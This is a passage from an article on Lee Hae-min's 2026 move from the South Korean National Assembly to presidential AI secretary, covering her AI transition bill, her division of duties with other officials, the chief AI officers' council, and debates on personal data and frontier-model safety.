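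Businesses have long opposed similar ideas. In 2017 the European Parliament rejected a proposed "robot tax" to pay for retraining workers, after the robot industry warned that it would harm competitiveness and jobs. A charge on automation may discourage companies from making investments that would raise their productivity, or encourage them to move work abroad. Lee's exemptions weaken this objection, because a company that automates and keeps its staff might owe nothing. But if most companies avoided the charge this way, the fund would have little money for people who lost their jobs at other companies.

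Another way to raise the money was a tax on excess profits from AI, which the Segye Ilbo newspaper covered alongside a robot tax in its June 2026 report on sharing the wealth from AI. Lee's charge would probably miss a company that made large profits from AI without dismissing anyone, whereas a profits tax would apply to it. But a profits tax would give companies no particular reason to keep their workers.

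The Korea Times (2026) reported in February that Choi Eun-seok and ten other lawmakers from the conservative People Power Party had proposed a milder bill. They wanted the national AI strategy to cover job security and help for workers changing roles. Their bill followed public worry about Atlas, Hyundai Motor's humanoid robot. It put the duty on the government, while Lee's bill would also make companies consult and pay.

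Lee promised to listen to industry and labour as the bill went through the Assembly, but she left too soon to do so as its sponsor. Committees normally wait 20 days before taking up an entirely new law, and she left after 18. The bill does not lapse with her departure and can stay pending until the Assembly's term ends in May 2028. Edaily's *이해민 AI수석 “AI 전환서 사람이 탈락하면 안돼”…‘AI 기본사회법’ 탄력* (2026) suggested in its headline that her nomination would give the bill momentum, and quoted her as saying that people must not drop out in the transition to AI.

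### The National Policy Committee

Lee had moved from the Science and ICT Committee to the National Policy Committee by the time she introduced the AI transition bill. The Assembly reassigns members to committees halfway through its four-year term, so the move alone does not suggest a dispute or a demotion.

In an interview with Edaily on 19 August, she said she wanted to go beyond the "big picture" of AI and make rules for finance and personal data, both of which her new committee handles. She had already said in 2024 that she expected more specific laws in each field to follow the AI Basic Act. Lending is one of the high-impact uses of AI under the Act, and the law on personal data affects what companies can use to train their models.

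Edaily published the interview on 30 August, the day of her nomination. She had spent at most about three months on the committee.

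## Presidential secretary for AI, from September 2026

The post Lee took over had been empty for four months. Its first holder, Ha Jung-woo, used to run the AI research centre at Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver. He left Cheong Wa Dae in late April 2026 to stand in a by-election in Busan, which he lost. Im Mun-yeong, the standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Council, the presidential body that sets long-term AI strategy, also left to stand for election and won a seat in Gwangju.

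Of the government's three main AI officials, only the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was still in place. In May he also took charge of the council, and his ministry took on much of the work of coordinating other ministries, according to 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*.

The press first named another candidate for the post. On 17 June, 장 (2026), in *[단독] AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다* reported that the presidential office had all but settled on Lee Gi-hyuk, who managed Amazon Web Services' work with South Korean start-ups. The article also named Ha as the likely minister for small businesses and Park Tae-woong, who headed one of the council's subcommittees, as Im's likely successor. None of these appointments happened, and the presidential office gave no public explanation.

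According to the article, one possible obstacle was that an executive from an American cloud company would have had to steer the government's policy of giving South Korea its own AI models and computing power. Lee had also worked for an American technology company, Google, but she had left four years earlier, so the conflict of interest was less direct.

### The appointment and the job

Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, announced Lee's nomination on 30 August, along with those of six ministers. He said her appointment and that of a new aide for "mega projects" would help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers and spread the use of AI among the public, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean president nominates new cabinet, presidential office officials* (2026). As a senior secretary, Lee didn't need the Assembly hearing that ministers must go through, so she could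 start on 1 September.

In a Facebook statement on the day of her nomination, she promised to act as a "control tower", the usual Korean term for an office that directs the work of several ministries. She said AI policy had to move from declarations to execution and produce services that people would notice. She also said she had gone into politics so that the whole public could enjoy the results of AI and science, ZDNet Korea reported. She had not mentioned AI in her promise on joining the RKP in 2024. Her interest in it may well be older, but she now described it as more central to her original motives than she had then.

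The "Future Planning" half of her title extends her role beyond AI. iNews24 reported that she has four secretaries under her, responsible for national AI policy, science and technology research, population, and climate, environment and energy. The AI policy job later went to Lee Ji-su, a former Samsung Electronics executive. The aide for mega projects, Lee Won-ju, came from the climate and energy ministry. 장 expected him to handle large energy and industrial projects, leaving Lee Hae-min more time for policy and for coordination between ministries.

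She shares responsibility for AI policy with Bae and with Ha, who returned as the council's standing vice chair in the same reshuffle. The table is based on Jang's account of how the three would divide the work.

| Official | Position | Expected role | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Hae-min | AI secretary | Set priorities and settle issues between ministries | Google, National Assembly |
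| Ha Jung-woo | Standing vice chair, National AI Strategy Council | Develop long-term strategy with companies, universities and research institutes | Naver Cloud, AI secretary |
| Bae Kyung-hoon | Science minister and deputy prime minister | Carry out the main programmes, such as Korean AI models, chips and the national computing centre | LG AI Research |

Lee has the lowest formal rank of the three. Bae is a deputy prime minister, and Ha's post ranks with a minister's, according to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026). As a senior secretary, Lee ranks with a vice minister and can't give either of them orders. Her influence depends on her access to the president and on whether ministries believe she speaks for him.

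### A gesture to the RKP

In her statement, Lee also called for "recovery" after months of division in the "democratic camp" and offered to serve as a bridge. Financial News reported that supporters of the Democratic Party and the RKP had been quarrelling over whether the two parties should merge, and that unnamed political observers saw her appointment as an attempt by the president to unite them.

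The rest of the reshuffle makes this reading more plausible. The president also nominated Yong Hye-in, the Basic Income Party's only lawmaker, as minister of gender equality and family. According to Edaily, Lee was the RKP's secretary-general, in charge of running the party organisation, when Cho Kuk resigned as leader on 4 June. Kang gave only the AI reasons for choosing her, but her appointment could give the president both an AI specialist and better relations with the RKP.

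If unity was the aim, it didn't come quickly. In mid-September, Democratic Party leader Kim Min-seok wanted an alliance with the RKP and the Basic Income Party before the 2028 general election, but neither party was very receptive, according to 조 (2026), in *[뉴스분석] 섭섭한 용혜인과 뿔난 조국...김민석, '2028년 총선 연대' 성공할까*. The headline described Cho as angry and Yong as hurt.

### Her seat in the Assembly

Lee had to give up her seat to take the job. Article 29 of the National Assembly Act lets lawmakers serve as ministers (Kim, 2026, *Yong Hye-in, the first lawmaker born in the 1990s*), but not as presidential secretaries. Yong Hye-in could therefore plan to stay in the Assembly as a minister. By custom, however, even ministers resign from the Assembly if they hold a list seat, because the next candidate on the list can replace them without a by-election.

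The RKP lost an AI specialist but kept the seat, since the next candidate on its list takes over. Yong's resignation, by contrast, would have left her Basic Income Party with no lawmakers, because she had won her seat on the Democratic Party's satellite list, where a Democrat was next in line.

Reports of Lee's move do not name her successor. Baek Seon-hee, the thirteenth candidate on the RKP's list, took Cho's seat in December 2024, so the fourteenth was next in line unless another of the party's seats had become vacant since. It is also unclear whether Lee remained a member of the RKP. Later reports on her work identify her only by her government post.

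### Reservations about the appointment

Most industry comment was favourable. ZDNet Korea reported hopes that Lee's experience in business and lawmaking would make the government's AI strategy more concrete. But the same experience made her hard to replace in the Assembly. One person in the industry said she was leaving just as lawmakers needed to follow up the AI Basic Act and revise the rules for individual industries.

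Lee answered this only indirectly in her statement, saying that she had worked on legislation and would now work on carrying out policy. She can still influence new laws, because South Korea's government can propose bills and her office helps set its priorities. But she can no longer question ministers in committee, and she now works for the government whose spending on AI she used to examine.

장 also reported a worry that the three offices would interfere with one another. If the council became involved in individual projects, or Cheong Wa Dae became involved in carrying them out, several bodies might review the same project, which would slow decisions.

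At his first press conference, on 31 August, Ha promised to "actively coordinate issues among government ministries", Nam reported, which is almost exactly what 장 had described as Lee's job. Ha also wanted to make it easier to get permits for AI data centres. Lee had sponsored one of the bills behind the AI Data Centre Act, under which companies will apply to Bae's ministry for those permits. All three officials could therefore claim responsibility for the permit problem. That could speed up permits if they agree, but a company with a stalled project may not know which of them to contact.

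장 also questioned how much agreement Lee, as an RKP lawmaker, could build with the ruling party and the ministries. The two parties had voted much the same way on AI, so the difficulty may be more about personal trust than policy.

The iNews24 columnist 정종오 had praised Lee's work in the 2025 audit and thought her suitable for the post, but he raised a different criticism. He wrote that the holder was not just an "AI secretary", that the government already put AI first in everything, and that the science ministry behaved like a ministry of AI. He feared that the office would neglect basic research, which needs planning over ten years or more, and the urgent problems of the low birth rate and climate change, in favor of results the president could show within his five-year term.

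His concern had some basis, since Lee's statement mentioned science and technology alongside AI but not population or climate. She is not known to have replied to him. Her reported work since then has also been about AI and data, but most of the reports come from technology news sites, which would be less likely to cover a meeting on the birth rate.

### The council of chief AI officers

Each ministry's chief AI officer sits on a council that Lee and Ha chair jointly. Lee first chaired a meeting on 2 October, while Ha was abroad. ZDNet Korea reported that it was the council's fifth meeting and its first since January. The vacancy in the AI secretary post explains only part of that gap, because Ha held the post until late April.

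Lee told the officers that she had seen the same problem in business and in the Assembly, where good policies got stuck or slowed down between ministries. She wanted the council to solve such problems instead of just listening to each ministry's report, according to *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재* (박, 2026). The council had grown from 28 bodies of ministerial rank to 42 by adding 14 lower-ranking agencies, such as those for civil service personnel, government legislation and national data.

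There were five items on the agenda. The National AI Strategy Council presented a draft framework for AI legislation across the government. The interior ministry reported on a system for sharing data between public bodies and asked the others to cooperate, and the privacy regulator raised the protection of personal data in the public sector. The science ministry asked for data and programming interfaces for "AI for All", the government's plan to give the whole public access to AI services, which was due to launch in December. (A programming interface lets one computer system request information from another.)

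"AI for All" shows why Lee's complaint matters. A parent might ask a public AI assistant which childcare benefits she can claim. The science ministry can provide the model and the chips, but other ministries have the benefit rules and residence records, and the privacy regulator has a say in how the assistant may combine them. If any of these bodies delays, she gets an incomplete answer or none.

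Neither 박 nor ZDNet Korea reported any decisions from the meeting. Lee said that she would hold it regularly and that ministries should bring their own proposals for joint work. ZDNet Korea reported that she also wanted it to become a body that settles disputes and makes decisions. That is ambitious for a meeting of officials who answer to their own ministers. Having 42 members may also make agreement harder, although the new members include agencies whose help the others need.

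### Safety, personal data and frontier models

On 1 November, Lee spoke at a public forum on personal data in Seoul, which the interior ministry and the privacy regulator had organised for about 200 citizens. She said that safety and trust were a foundation that let innovation go further, not a barrier to it, ZDNet Korea reported. She argued that even a powerful car was only worthwhile if it had good brakes.

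She applied this to AI agents, which carry out tasks for people instead of only answering questions. She said humans had to be able to decide how far AI may use personal data, and that the standard should start from citizens' rights and agreement in society. The regulator's chair, Song Kyung-hee, said the weakness of the present system is that people click "I agree" several times a day but seldom read the terms carefully.

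Agents make that weakness worse. An agent that books a medical appointment might need the user's calendar, symptoms, insurance details and bank card, and might pass some of these to other services. The user can't easily foresee all of this when she first consents. The agent could ask her at every step, but then it would save her little time. In the reported remarks, Lee set out a principle for such cases but no rule. Her principle also has to be compatible with the October agenda, since "AI for All" needs ministries to open up more of their data.

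Her remarks about brakes concerned personal data, not frontier models, the most capable AI systems. News searches up to early December 2026 found no statement from her about frontier models as AI secretary, and no public act after the November speech. Ha has instead spoken for the government's AI team on that subject.

At his August press conference, Ha argued that South Korea had to be able to build such models itself, because other countries could cut off access to theirs. He pointed to the US export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June. But he also wanted to review the government's programme for Korean models, which faced doubts about how it evaluated the models and whether they could compete.

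The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies warned on 12 September that AI might outgrow human control, and the National AI Strategy Council responded with a seminar on 1 October about whether to slow development. Kim Sung-hoon, head of the Korean AI company Upstage, said that if South Korea slowed down, it would fall permanently behind the big foreign companies. He wanted the country to catch up first and consider limits afterwards. Ha similarly called safe frontier AI "not a choice but a necessity", iNews24 reported.

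Kim's argument is strongest against South Korea slowing down alone. It applies less to an international agreement to slow down, which would bind South Korea's competitors too. It also leaves open what the country should do about risks from the models it already uses. Lee Han-ul of the AI security company AIM Intelligence suggested that South Korea build its own ability to test and control models while working with other countries.

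Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said the existing legal categories, high-impact AI and models above a computing threshold, could not deal adequately with frontier systems, whose abilities are broad and hard to predict. "High-impact AI", which was Lee's term, is a category based on fields of use. It suits a system built for one purpose, but a frontier model can move between fields or do harm outside all of them. Lee had expected later laws to add detail to the AI Basic Act, and the draft that came before her council the next day could begin to do that. It is unclear from the reports whether the draft covers frontier models.
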